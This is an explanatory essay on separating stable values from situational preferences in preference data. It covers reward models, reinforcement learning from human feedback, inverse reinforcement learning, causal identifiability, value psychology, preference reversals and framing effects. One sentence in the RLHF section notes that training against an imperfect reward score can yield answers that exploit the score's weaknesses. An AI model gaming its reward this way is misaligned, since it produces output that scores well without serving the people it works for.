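# Using variation across contexts to separate stable values from situational preferences

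## Preference data and the argument for comparing contexts

Preference data are records of which of two or more options a person chose or rated higher. Examples include a shopper's purchases and a paid annotator's judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. Companies that build AI systems collect many such records, fit a statistical model to them and use the model to steer how the systems behave. The hope is that choices reveal values, which are things a person cares about that persist over time, guide choices in many kinds of situation and survive the person's own reflection. But choices also depend on circumstances, such as the task and the time available. A preference that holds only because of such circumstances, and lapses when they change, is a situational preference. A single record is not enough to tell whether a choice reflects a value or a situational preference.

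One proposed remedy borrows from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and not just associations. The remedy is to gather a person's choices from several contexts, where a context is the task, setting, time or way of asking in which the person makes a choice, and keep only the relations between the options' features and the choices that stay the same in all of them. This works only if the relations that remain reflect what the person values, and that assumption needs to be justified.

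*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a test of what language models generalise from people's choices, describes a healthcare assistant that learns from a patient's past choices of doctor. The patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatment at length, even when this means a longer wait for an appointment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. The record therefore fits two explanations equally well, that the patient wants a say in treatment or that the patient prefers family doctors. An assistant that learns the first will recommend any doctor who explains well. An assistant that learns the second will recommend only family doctors, including curt ones, and steer the patient away from a cardiologist who explains everything.

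### From choices to scores

A preference record in AI training usually has three parts: a prompt, the answer the annotator preferred and the one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information had a cut-off date and that a recent source would be safer. The annotator preferred the second answer. It gave a different name, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

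The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a culture, and often short of time, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Developers still use comparisons because, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

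To turn comparisons into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option has a score, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Since the curve never reaches 100%, the model allows for slips and changes of mind, but it treats them as noise. If time pressure pushes an annotator toward short answers all afternoon, the effect is systematic, and it ends up in the scores unless the designer has added a term for it.

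A reward model is a learned function that scores options so that the scores predict recorded choices. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

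Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the same is true if the amount added differs for each prompt. So when annotators compare answers only within a prompt, we can't tell from the scores of a good medical answer and a good poem which one people care about more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

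During training, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually add a penalty for straying far from the language model's starting behaviour because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training against an imperfect score can otherwise produce answers that exploit the score's weaknesses. Mistakes in the scores therefore affect how the assistant behaves. If the reward model gave the credit to the specialty, it would train an assistant to recommend family doctors, and further training would make the assistant do so more reliably.

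### Learning a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and described a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every option then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. This rule is sensible, but it is the designer's choice rather than something inferred from the data.

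Sun and van der Schaar classify learning from preference pairs as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer an aim from what people did. Imitation, by contrast, copies the behaviour without inferring the aim.

The inferred reward may also differ by context. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) had GPT-5.1 write exemplary answers to the same kinds of prompt for adults and for children. They described every answer by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. For each audience, they fitted a separate classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from another system's and used its output as the reward, so a feature could count differently for children and adults. Given a random answer from each system, the classifier scored GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

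The reward was also useful in training. After learning to copy the demonstrations, a small language model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, as judged by another language model. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. However, the method recovered GPT-5.1's pattern of answering children, from data in which no child made any choices.

### Causal graphs, confounders and identifiability

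A causal graph is a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the patient's graph, one arrow runs from "explains at length" to "patient chooses this doctor". The assistant needs to know whether a second arrow runs there from "is a family doctor".

If the second arrow is missing, the specialty is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts choices in some data without being a reason for them. It predicts them well until the data include a talkative cardiologist.

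In the original story, the link between manner and specialty is a coincidence, but such links often have a cause. A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so the two go together whether or not one produces the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they would also be more likely to find work without the programme, so simply comparing people who enrolled with people who did not overstates the programme's effect.

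Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find the same structure in preference data whenever the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Their expertise affects both which answers they judge and how they rate them. A reward model trained without a record of who judged each answer can learn to score jargon highly for any layperson who asks an unusual medical question.

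An intervention sets a variable in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. In a randomised drug trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and insurance no longer influence it as they normally would. For the patient, an experimenter could pair manner and specialty by coin flip, so that curt family doctors and talkative cardiologists appear as often as talkative family doctors and curt cardiologists. If the patient's choices then depended on manner and not on specialty, the earlier link between specialty and choice was spurious.

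Without an intervention, even unlimited data may not settle the matter. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Suppose explaining at length adds *a* to a doctor's score and being a family doctor adds *b*. Suppose also that every recorded choice is between a family doctor who explains at length and a specialist who is brief, and that the patient chooses the family doctor 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives *a* + *b* ≈ 2. More records of this kind would measure the sum more precisely but could not determine *a* and *b* separately.

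| *a* (explains at length) | *b* (family doctor) | Thorough family doctor over brief specialist | Thorough cardiologist over brief family doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Causal graphs can be unidentifiable in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if X causes Y and Y causes Z, the three variables have the same pattern of dependence as they would if Z caused Y and Y caused X, or if Y caused both X and Z. Observation cannot distinguish these graphs without a further assumption, such as which variable came first in time.

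Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated also cause trouble, although enough data would help in this case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public set of rated chatbot answers and computed artificial preference labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness one quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two qualities diverged, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where chance is 50%. The usual check measures accuracy only on more data of the same kind, so it would have missed most of the damage. The correlation across the whole public set is 0.63, so the problem is not unusual.

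The same paper lists conditions under which observed choices do reveal what a person would choose in unseen cases. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make when given those options. No unrecorded variable may affect both which options appear and which one the person chooses. Every combination of options, or at least of their relevant features, must have some chance of appearing. The patient's record doesn't meet this last condition, because thorough cardiologists never appear in it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several environments. In the causal methods, an environment is a labelled batch of data from one context or source.

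### The argument in five premises

A second environment could help. Suppose the patient develops a heart condition and now chooses only among cardiologists. Both doctors have the same specialty, so it drops out of the comparison and the thorough doctor's lead is *a*. If the patient picks the thorough cardiologist 88% of the time, *a* is 2. The earlier sum then implies that *b* is 0, which means specialty had no effect on the patient's choices.

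The subtraction is valid only if *a* is the same in both environments. If a frightening illness has made the patient want explanations more, *a* may have been 1 before the illness, in which case *b* was 1 and the specialty did matter.

The general method looks for invariant relations between features and choices, meaning relations that are the same in every environment. This search can be built into training, for example with invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation of the data on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. Inferring what a person values from these invariant relations requires five premises.

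1. Something in a person's choices persists across contexts. This is false if each context brings its own preferences and nothing carries over to the next.
2. What varies with context is no part of that persisting something. This is false if a value itself calls for different choices in different contexts, as when a patient who wants good care asks for a long talk before planned surgery and for instant action in an emergency.
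3. The contexts observed differ enough, and in the right ways. This is false if thorough doctors are family doctors in every context on record, however many contexts there are.
4. A learner can find the part that does not vary. This is false if the data leave several candidates for that part, or if no workable training method arrives at the right one.
5. That part is the person's values and not a stable error. This is false if the person makes the same mistake everywhere, for example by always taking a long explanation for a sign of medical skill.

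The forum post *Data for IRL*, on what inverse reinforcement learning would need in order to learn human values, argues that a learner needs records from many settings because what a value means depends on context. Safety, for example, means one thing in a debate on nuclear disarmament and another in a debate on Covid-19 measures. The post also suggests that if Alice acts on a value in one context but not in another, she may only be following a social norm in the first. These two points are in tension, because a value that really does depend on context would produce the same pattern in her choices.

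The post also describes someone who takes a longer route because they do not know of a shortcut, and a learner that infers they are attracted to something along the way. A commenter replied that such ignorance and poor planning seemed to be the central obstacles, and that the context-dependence of values did not seem crucial.

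## Stable values and situational preferences defined

Premise 1 is that something in a person's choices persists across contexts. Whether this premise is true depends on what "persists" means, because people call a preference stable for three reasons: it lasts for years, it holds in many kinds of situations, or the person still stands by it after thinking it over.

An attitude or state can have some of these properties without having all three. A liking for vanilla ice cream can last a lifetime and affect only the choice of dessert. A bad mood affects how someone drives, works and talks to their children, but it may be gone by evening. A person can also sincerely approve of patience for decades while rarely being patient. A value has all three properties, whereas a situational preference, however strong, ends when the circumstances that produced it end.

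### Second-order desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of endorsement in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish to stop craving cigarettes. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and who wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. If he takes the drug anyway because of the craving, he acts on a desire that he does not endorse.

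This makes it harder to infer values from choices. The unwilling addict may take the drug at home, at work and on holiday for twenty years. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad of the addiction and would try to renew it if it faded. The two can leave identical records of drug-taking, so more records of the same kind will not show which of them values the drug. Other kinds of choice might, such as signing up for treatment, which an unwilling addict may do just as some gamblers ask casinos to bar them.

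Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should represent the person better than the craving does. Watson instead took a person's judgements about what is worth pursuing to represent the person. On either account, a motive's strength is different from the person's endorsement of it, and choices mostly reveal its strength.

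### Values, tastes, goals and moods

Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used psychological theory of values. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs are closely tied to feeling, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Values apply across situations, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns one kind of action or object. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. People also rank their values by importance. Schwartz derived ten basic values that he expected to find in every culture: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security.

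His definition covers breadth across situations better than it covers endorsement. In his main questionnaire, people rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives. This invites reflection, but respondents can answer without reflecting.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place values at the top of four layers of preference, above short-term wants, practical goals and the commitments that make up a person's identity. They note that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, so a different choice does not necessarily mean a different goal. They put preferences about one's own motives in the identity layer, so their "values" are closer to Schwartz's than to a definition that requires endorsement.

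| | Lasts for years | Guides many kinds of situation | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (honesty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taste (vanilla ice cream) | Often | No | Most people have no view |
| Habit (checking the phone) | Often | Sometimes | Often not |
| Goal (passing an exam) | Until the person reaches it | Rarely | Usually |
| Mood (irritability) | No | Yes | Rarely |

Surveys meant to measure values can easily measure circumstances instead. Ronald Inglehart's short survey classifies people by the goals they choose for their country. Materialists put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists put freedom and self-expression first. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced one of the goals, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs" and got substantially different numbers of materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when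 unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Respondents may have cared equally about security throughout and picked the goal that matched the current problem.

The same answer can also come from opposite values. Schwartz points out that someone who chooses "protecting freedom of speech" is probably tolerant, but could be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

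### Four hard cases

A lifelong liking for vanilla is not a value, because it guides only one kind of choice. But a search for relations that stay the same in every context will keep it, because it holds at home and in restaurants, in summer and in winter, with friends and alone. Separating tastes from values therefore requires records that cover different kinds of decision as well as many contexts.

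A woman who is otherwise always honest might say yes when her dying father asks whether his estranged son has forgiven him, even though she doesn't know. Her answer gives us little reason to think she never valued honesty. Schwartz's account of action explains how she could value honesty and still lie. A value's influence on an action depends on both its importance to the person and its relevance to that action, and what people do depends on trade-offs between the values involved.

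The simplest version multiplies importance by relevance. Suppose honesty has an importance of 5 for the woman and kindness 4. When a colleague asks whether a report contains errors, honesty might have a relevance of 1 and kindness 0.5, so honesty outweighs kindness by 5 to 2. At the deathbed, where the truth can no longer help her father plan anything, the relevances might be 0.5 and 1, so kindness outweighs honesty by 4 to 2.5. The importance of each value hasn't changed. But because the choices depend only on the products, an observer who sees only the two choices could explain them equally well by supposing that honesty had become less important to her. To tell the explanations apart, the observer needs separate evidence about relevance.

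A single value can also require opposite acts. A host who cares about his guests pours wine for one and keeps it away from another who is recovering from alcoholism. His behaviour looks inconsistent if the learner's data include only whether he offered wine, but one rule explains both choices if the data also include what each guest needs. So whether a value appears invariant depends partly on which features the data include.

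The last case is a new parent who gives up mountaineering and starts buying insurance. Perhaps security has become more important to her, or perhaps it always mattered and now affects more of her decisions. One way to test this is to see whether the old preference returns when her circumstances change again. According to the German science news service idw, Zoch and Kapelle found that parents reported slightly less concern about environmental and climate issues around the birth of a child, and returned to their earlier level once the child reached school age. That looks like a situational change, although the pattern differed between mothers and fathers, and concern about an issue is an attitude rather than a basic value.

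Broader aims seem to change less. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* followed 248 parents and 294 people in relationships without children, and found that the importance they gave to goals such as achievement, altruism and intimacy was highly stable, with little average change. The waiting test is limited, though, because many of the circumstances of parenthood never go away, and the parent may never be able to show whether her old preference would have come back. A separate problem arises if her values themselves have changed, because older records no longer describe her.

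### How long values last

Long-term surveys offer the most direct evidence on whether values persist. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of Schwartz's values seven times.

The correlation between a person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020 equals 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.61 and the median 0.70. Baby boomers averaged 0.64 and millennials 0.48. A quarter of the sample scored below 0.47, and one person's order almost completely reversed.

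Leijen and colleagues also measured whether people kept their rank on each value, for example whether those who cared most about security in 2008 still cared most in 2020. The twelve-year correlation averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. Even between consecutive surveys, only one to three years apart, the correlation was just 0.53, so the longer gap probably explains little of why 0.44 seems low for something that supposedly guides a life.

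Noise in the answers could explain this pattern. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) sets out a way to separate noise from real change when researchers have surveyed people at least three times. Noise lowers every correlation once, by a factor called the reliability. Real change accumulates, so its effects multiply from one interval to the next. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the true stabilities over the first and second interval, then:

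correlation of surveys 1 and 2 = reliability × *s*₁

correlation of surveys 2 and 3 = reliability × *s*₂

correlation of surveys 1 and 3 = reliability × *s*₁ × *s*₂

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability. Correlations of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256 give a reliability of 0.8 and true stabilities of 0.8 and 0.4.

The same reasoning applies to the seven Dutch surveys. If real change had caused the whole shortfall in each of the six intervals, the correlation between 2008 and 2020 would have been about 0.02. It was 0.44, which by the formula implies a reliability of about 0.55 and a true twelve-year stability of about 0.80. These figures are rough because the calculation treats the averages for nine values as if they belonged to one value and assumes that every survey was equally reliable. Still, they suggest that most of the apparent instability comes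 from measurement noise, which here includes anything that affected a person's answers on one occasion and had gone by the next, such as passing circumstances or carelessness.

How stable values appear also depends on how researchers ask about them. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports experiments that measured people's life values twice within minutes, when no real change was likely. Picking the most and least important items from a set gave more repeatable results than ranking.

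Other long-term studies agree that values persist, but also find gradual change. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. Correlations between successive surveys averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All the values measured changed up to about age 40. Concern for others and attachment to security and tradition grew with age, while the pursuit of status and success declined.

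These findings are compatible because if everyone becomes a little more traditional at the same rate, nobody's rank changes. For premise 1, they mean that a person's priorities usually last long enough for a learner to find them in a few years of data, with less confidence for young people. But all of this evidence is self-reported, and the premise is about choices.

### Consistency across situations

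Psychologists distinguish traits, which are a person's lasting tendencies, from states, which are conditions at a particular moment. A usually anxious person and a usually calm person can be equally nervous before an operation. Traits also differ from values, since someone can be untidy by disposition and still think order is important.

Early researchers expected traits to show up directly in behaviour. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see whether the outgoing ones were outgoing everywhere. Such studies typically found that behaviour in one situation correlated only weakly with behaviour in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed these correlations, which seldom exceeded 0.3, and argued that psychologists had greatly overestimated how consistently people behave.

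One reply was that a single act is a poor measure of a tendency. Suppose the correlation between a person's behaviour on any two occasions is 0.2. By a standard formula for combining measurements, the correlation between the average of twenty occasions and the average of twenty others is 0.83, because the peculiarities of each occasion tend to cancel out. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen analysed reports on 3,512 randomly chosen moments in the lives of 42 people. They found that people's average levels were often highly stable and consistent, even though single responses were rarely very consistent.

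Averages can also hide stable patterns in how a person responds to different situations. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children with emotional disturbances behaved in different social situations at a summer camp. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall but responded aggressively to very different situations. Mischel and his colleagues concluded that people have stable if-then patterns. One child may repeatedly lash out if a peer teases him but stay calm if an adult scolds him, while another repeatedly does the reverse. Variation that looks like inconsistency when an observer ignores the situation can then be the most characteristic thing about the person. Later measurements in daily life showed that such patterns differ between people but are only moderately stable.

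If this is right, premise 1 can be true even when no single behaviour persists, because the if-then pattern does. The causal method would also be harder to apply, because a learner that discards everything that varies with the situation would keep the children's equal averages and lose the difference between them. However, these studies measured feelings and behaviour, and a child can consistently respond to teasing with aggression without valuing aggression.

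People's reports of their values also vary with the situation. According to *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, the importance astronauts gave to power and hedonism rose and then fell during a mission, while benevolence fell and then recovered. Self-direction and universalism showed no clear trend. The ratings seem to reflect both lasting priorities and temporary responses to life in orbit, so even a questionnaire designed to measure values partly measures responses to the situation.

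### Trade-offs in eight people's judgements

For AI, a more relevant test is whether priorities inferred from a person's past judgements carry over to new cases. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, tried this with a system called SOLAR. They used data from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected the eight most active commenters. Each had given at least 1,782 verdicts, for a total of 18,669.

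A language model read every story and comment, listed the values in conflict and noted which one the commenter put first. Lee and Goldwasser grouped these values into 111 broader ones and counted how often each came first. When respect for boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one commenter favoured boundaries 90% of the time and another only 45%. Nearly all eight commenters put good communication ahead of emotional influence and accountability. One put personal autonomy first in most conflicts, but not when it conflicted with respect for authority.

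They then gave GPT-4o five items from a commenter's history and had it predict that person's verdict on a new story. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts. A story counts as controversial if fewer than 70% of commenters on the forum agreed on the verdict.

| What GPT-4o saw before predicting | All stories | Controversial stories |
|---|---|---|
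| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The same person's comments on similar stories | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| Material chosen by the same person's value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 |

The trade-offs helped most where people disagreed, which is where individual priorities should matter. This supports premise 1 only modestly, because a person's history also shows how lenient they are. For the two commenters with the most lopsided verdicts, who called fewer than 8% of cases unacceptable, random comments from their own history worked as well as the trade-offs (73.3 versus 73.1). GPT-4o could have learned from either that these two people rarely blame anyone.

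Lee and Goldwasser also found that values with similar meanings tended to win and lose together, which they interpret as evidence of consistency. But a language model inferred the winning values from comments that were already defending a verdict, and nobody asked the commenters whether its inferences were right. All the verdicts also came from one forum, where people judge strangers, so the result provides little evidence about whether the commenters would have the same priorities at work or with their own families.

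The exceptions matter too. If someone puts boundaries first 90% of the time, the other 10% may be slips or may have a reason. Lee and Goldwasser imagine a commenter with an if-then pattern, who thinks it wrong to refuse to pay for a daughter's wedding but acceptable if she cancelled the previous one. When they made sure GPT-4o was given cases in which the person had judged differently, the score rose from 76.8 to 77.4.

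### Preference reversals and noise

A stricter test of stability is to measure the same preference in two ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Later experiments repeatedly found this pattern, called a preference reversal. Many researchers concluded that people do not have stable preferences and instead construct them for each task. If that were true in general, premise 1 would fail.

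*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion does not follow so easily. In its model, each person has one underlying value for a bet. Choosing and pricing both reveal that value imperfectly, and one task may be noisier than the other.

Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $30 at exactly $14, and an experimenter offers a sure $12 instead. Without noise, this person would always take the bet. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 when they choose and $2 when they state a price, they will take the sure $12 in 31% of choices but price the bet below $12 only 16% of the time. They seem more cautious when choosing, although the underlying preference is the same. If the sure amount is $16, they seem more cautious when pricing, because they take the $16 in 69% of choices but price the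 bet below it 84% of the time.

The usual test compares the two percentages across a group of people and treats a difference as evidence against stable preferences. This test is valid only if both tasks are equally noisy. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that stable preferences are compatible with any pair of percentages if we assume only that the errors average out to zero. To test stability, a researcher must assume more about the noise, and a failed test may mean only that this assumption was wrong.

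They worked out which pairs of percentages are possible under several assumptions and applied the results to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. Most experiments in both sets (72% and 80%) show the familiar pattern of greater caution in choices. The number that contradict stable preferences depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions tested together with stable preferences | Earlier experiments that reject them | Newer experiments that reject them |
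|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in both tasks | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise only | 3% | 0% |

So most preference reversals are compatible with stable preferences. This does not show that preferences are stable, because tests that allow so many outcomes will also fail to detect real instability. In the newer experiments, the same people both made choices and stated prices, which allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves and divided the data into 84 groups of related experiments. They rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were equal in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method.

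The differences did not all run in the traditional direction. When people compared a sure amount with a bet, they tended to be more cautious in choices than in prices if the bet had two possible outcomes, and more cautious in prices if it had three. Comparisons between two risky bets showed no consistent direction. Some of these rejections may reflect the bell-curve assumption, since the stated prices were noticeably lopsided. The results weaken the old argument that reversals show people have no stable preferences, but there is still good evidence that the way of asking affects the answer. It doesn't settle whether one underlying preference exists when the answers really do differ.

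Noise can also mislead a learner that compares contexts. The patient for whom a thorough explanation adds 2 to a doctor's score chooses the thorough doctor 88% of the time. If the patient is later tired and distracted, and the noise in their choices doubles, they choose the thorough doctor only 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that assumes constant noise will then estimate the weight as 1, and a learner that keeps only weights that are equal in every context would discard a value that had not changed. If the extra noise affects every feature equally, the ratios between the weights stay the same, and the learner could compare those instead. But it would still be making an assumption about noise, and the patient's choices would have to involve other features.

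## Irrelevant frames and relevant circumstances

Premise 2 is that whatever varies with context is not part of a person's lasting values. A learner that relies on this premise tries to remove every change in a person's choices across contexts. Whether that helps depends on why the choices changed.

A frame is a feature of the choice setting that changes what a person chooses but has no bearing on which option they prefer. The order of items on a menu is usually a frame. A circumstance is a feature that does affect which option the person prefers. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) illustrates the difference with someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. The choices conflict, but this is not a framing effect, because the weather changes what the person wants. It would be a framing effect if the person simply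 took whichever item was at the top of the menu.

Premise 2 is plausible for frames, because a learner that removes the effect of menu order gets closer to what the person wants. It can be false for circumstances. A learner that removes the effect of the season loses the one rule that explains both choices, which is that this person likes warm things in cold weather and cold things in warm weather.

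Goldin and Reck count a feature as a frame even if it makes one option more trouble to choose, provided it doesn't change which option the person would like to end up with. A long cancellation form is one example. A subscriber may reasonably keep paying for another month to avoid filling it in, but still prefer not to have the subscription.

### Why choices alone do not settle the matter

Suppose a café's regular customer orders ice cream on some days and hot chocolate on others, and the choice always follows one feature of the day. That feature is a circumstance if it is warm weather, but a frame if it is ice cream's position on the menu. The list of orders could be the same in both cases, and a thousand more orders would only repeat the pattern. Whether the feature is a circumstance or a frame depends on what the customer prefers, which is what the orders were supposed to reveal.

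The time of day can be both a frame and a circumstance in the same decision. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. The experimenters varied the times of choice and delivery separately. The time of delivery is plausibly a circumstance, because most workers would be hungrier late in the afternoon than just after lunch. But for the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose late in the afternoon. Their hunger while choosing had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later, so the time of choice looks like a frame. A learner whose data recorded only one time of day for each choice could not separate the two effects.

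That conclusion still depends on a judgement about what counts as a good reason for choosing differently, and that judgement can be wrong. Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that a restaurant's decor may change the experience of eating there. If it does, a diner who orders differently in different restaurants is not being inconsistent, and the decor belongs in the description of the options.

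An analyst can redescribe almost any option in this way. If "cake at the front of the counter" and "cake at the back" are different options, someone who always takes the dessert at the front has consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues credit this point to Michael Bacharach, who held that decision theory has no neutral way to decide which options are the same. An analyst can therefore turn any frame into a circumstance by describing the options finely enough, or make any circumstance look like a frame by describing them coarsely enough.

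The evidence therefore has to come from something other than the choices, such as what people think of their own changes of preference. In the forum post *Do I contradict myself?*, the writer's favourite film depends on mood. The writer wouldn't want to lose these changes of mood, but would like more control over them and might eliminate some very negative moods. By the writer's own standards, most moods are circumstances that a film recommender should take into account, and a few are closer to interference. The post concludes that a person's behaviour and ordinary preferences aren't enough to establish whether they are inconsistent, and that their preferences about those preferences, the second-order desires that Frankfurt described, are also needed.

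### Four assumptions and a privacy policy

Goldin and Reck start with a feature that the researcher has already labelled a frame, and work out how much people's choices reveal. Their main example is an imaginary internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company may use the data only if customers give permission, and 40% do. Under an opt-out policy, it may use the data unless customers object, and 65% don't. Each customer chooses once, under only one of the policies. A researcher who took these choices at face value would conclude from the opt-in policy that most customers want privacy, and from the opt-out policy that most don't mind sharing.

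Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- **Frame separability:** whether a customer prefers to share data does not depend on the policy. This is what makes the policy a frame.
- **Frame exogeneity:** the policy a customer faces is unrelated to what that customer would choose under either policy. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Consistency principle:** a customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what they choose. This is false if people make the same mistake in every frame.
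- **Frame monotonicity:** the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Here this means that nobody would share data under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

Economists traditionally assume that every choice reveals a preference. That can't be true here, because it would mean that a customer whose choice depends on the policy prefers both sharing and not sharing. The consistency principle keeps the assumption for customers whose choice doesn't depend on the policy.

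Monotonicity rules out one of the four possible kinds of customer, those who would defy the default. The customers who share under opt-in are therefore those who would share under either policy, and they make up 40% of the total. Those who refuse under opt-out would refuse under either policy, and they make up 35%. Because of exogeneity, both percentages apply to the same population, so the remaining 25% must be customers who go along with the default.

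| Kind of customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | Shares | Shares | 40% |
| Never shares | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Shares | 25% |
| Defies the default | Shares | Refuses | 0%, by assumption |

So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 53% of these (0.40 / 0.75) prefer to share. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share is between 40%, if none of the default followers do, and 65%, if they all do.

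We can infer little about most individuals from these facts about a population. A customer who shares data under opt-out may be happy to do so or may never have noticed the setting. Only someone who chooses against the default reveals a preference. To learn one person's preferences, an assistant would need to see that person choose under both policies, and Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people encounter two frames can affect what they choose.

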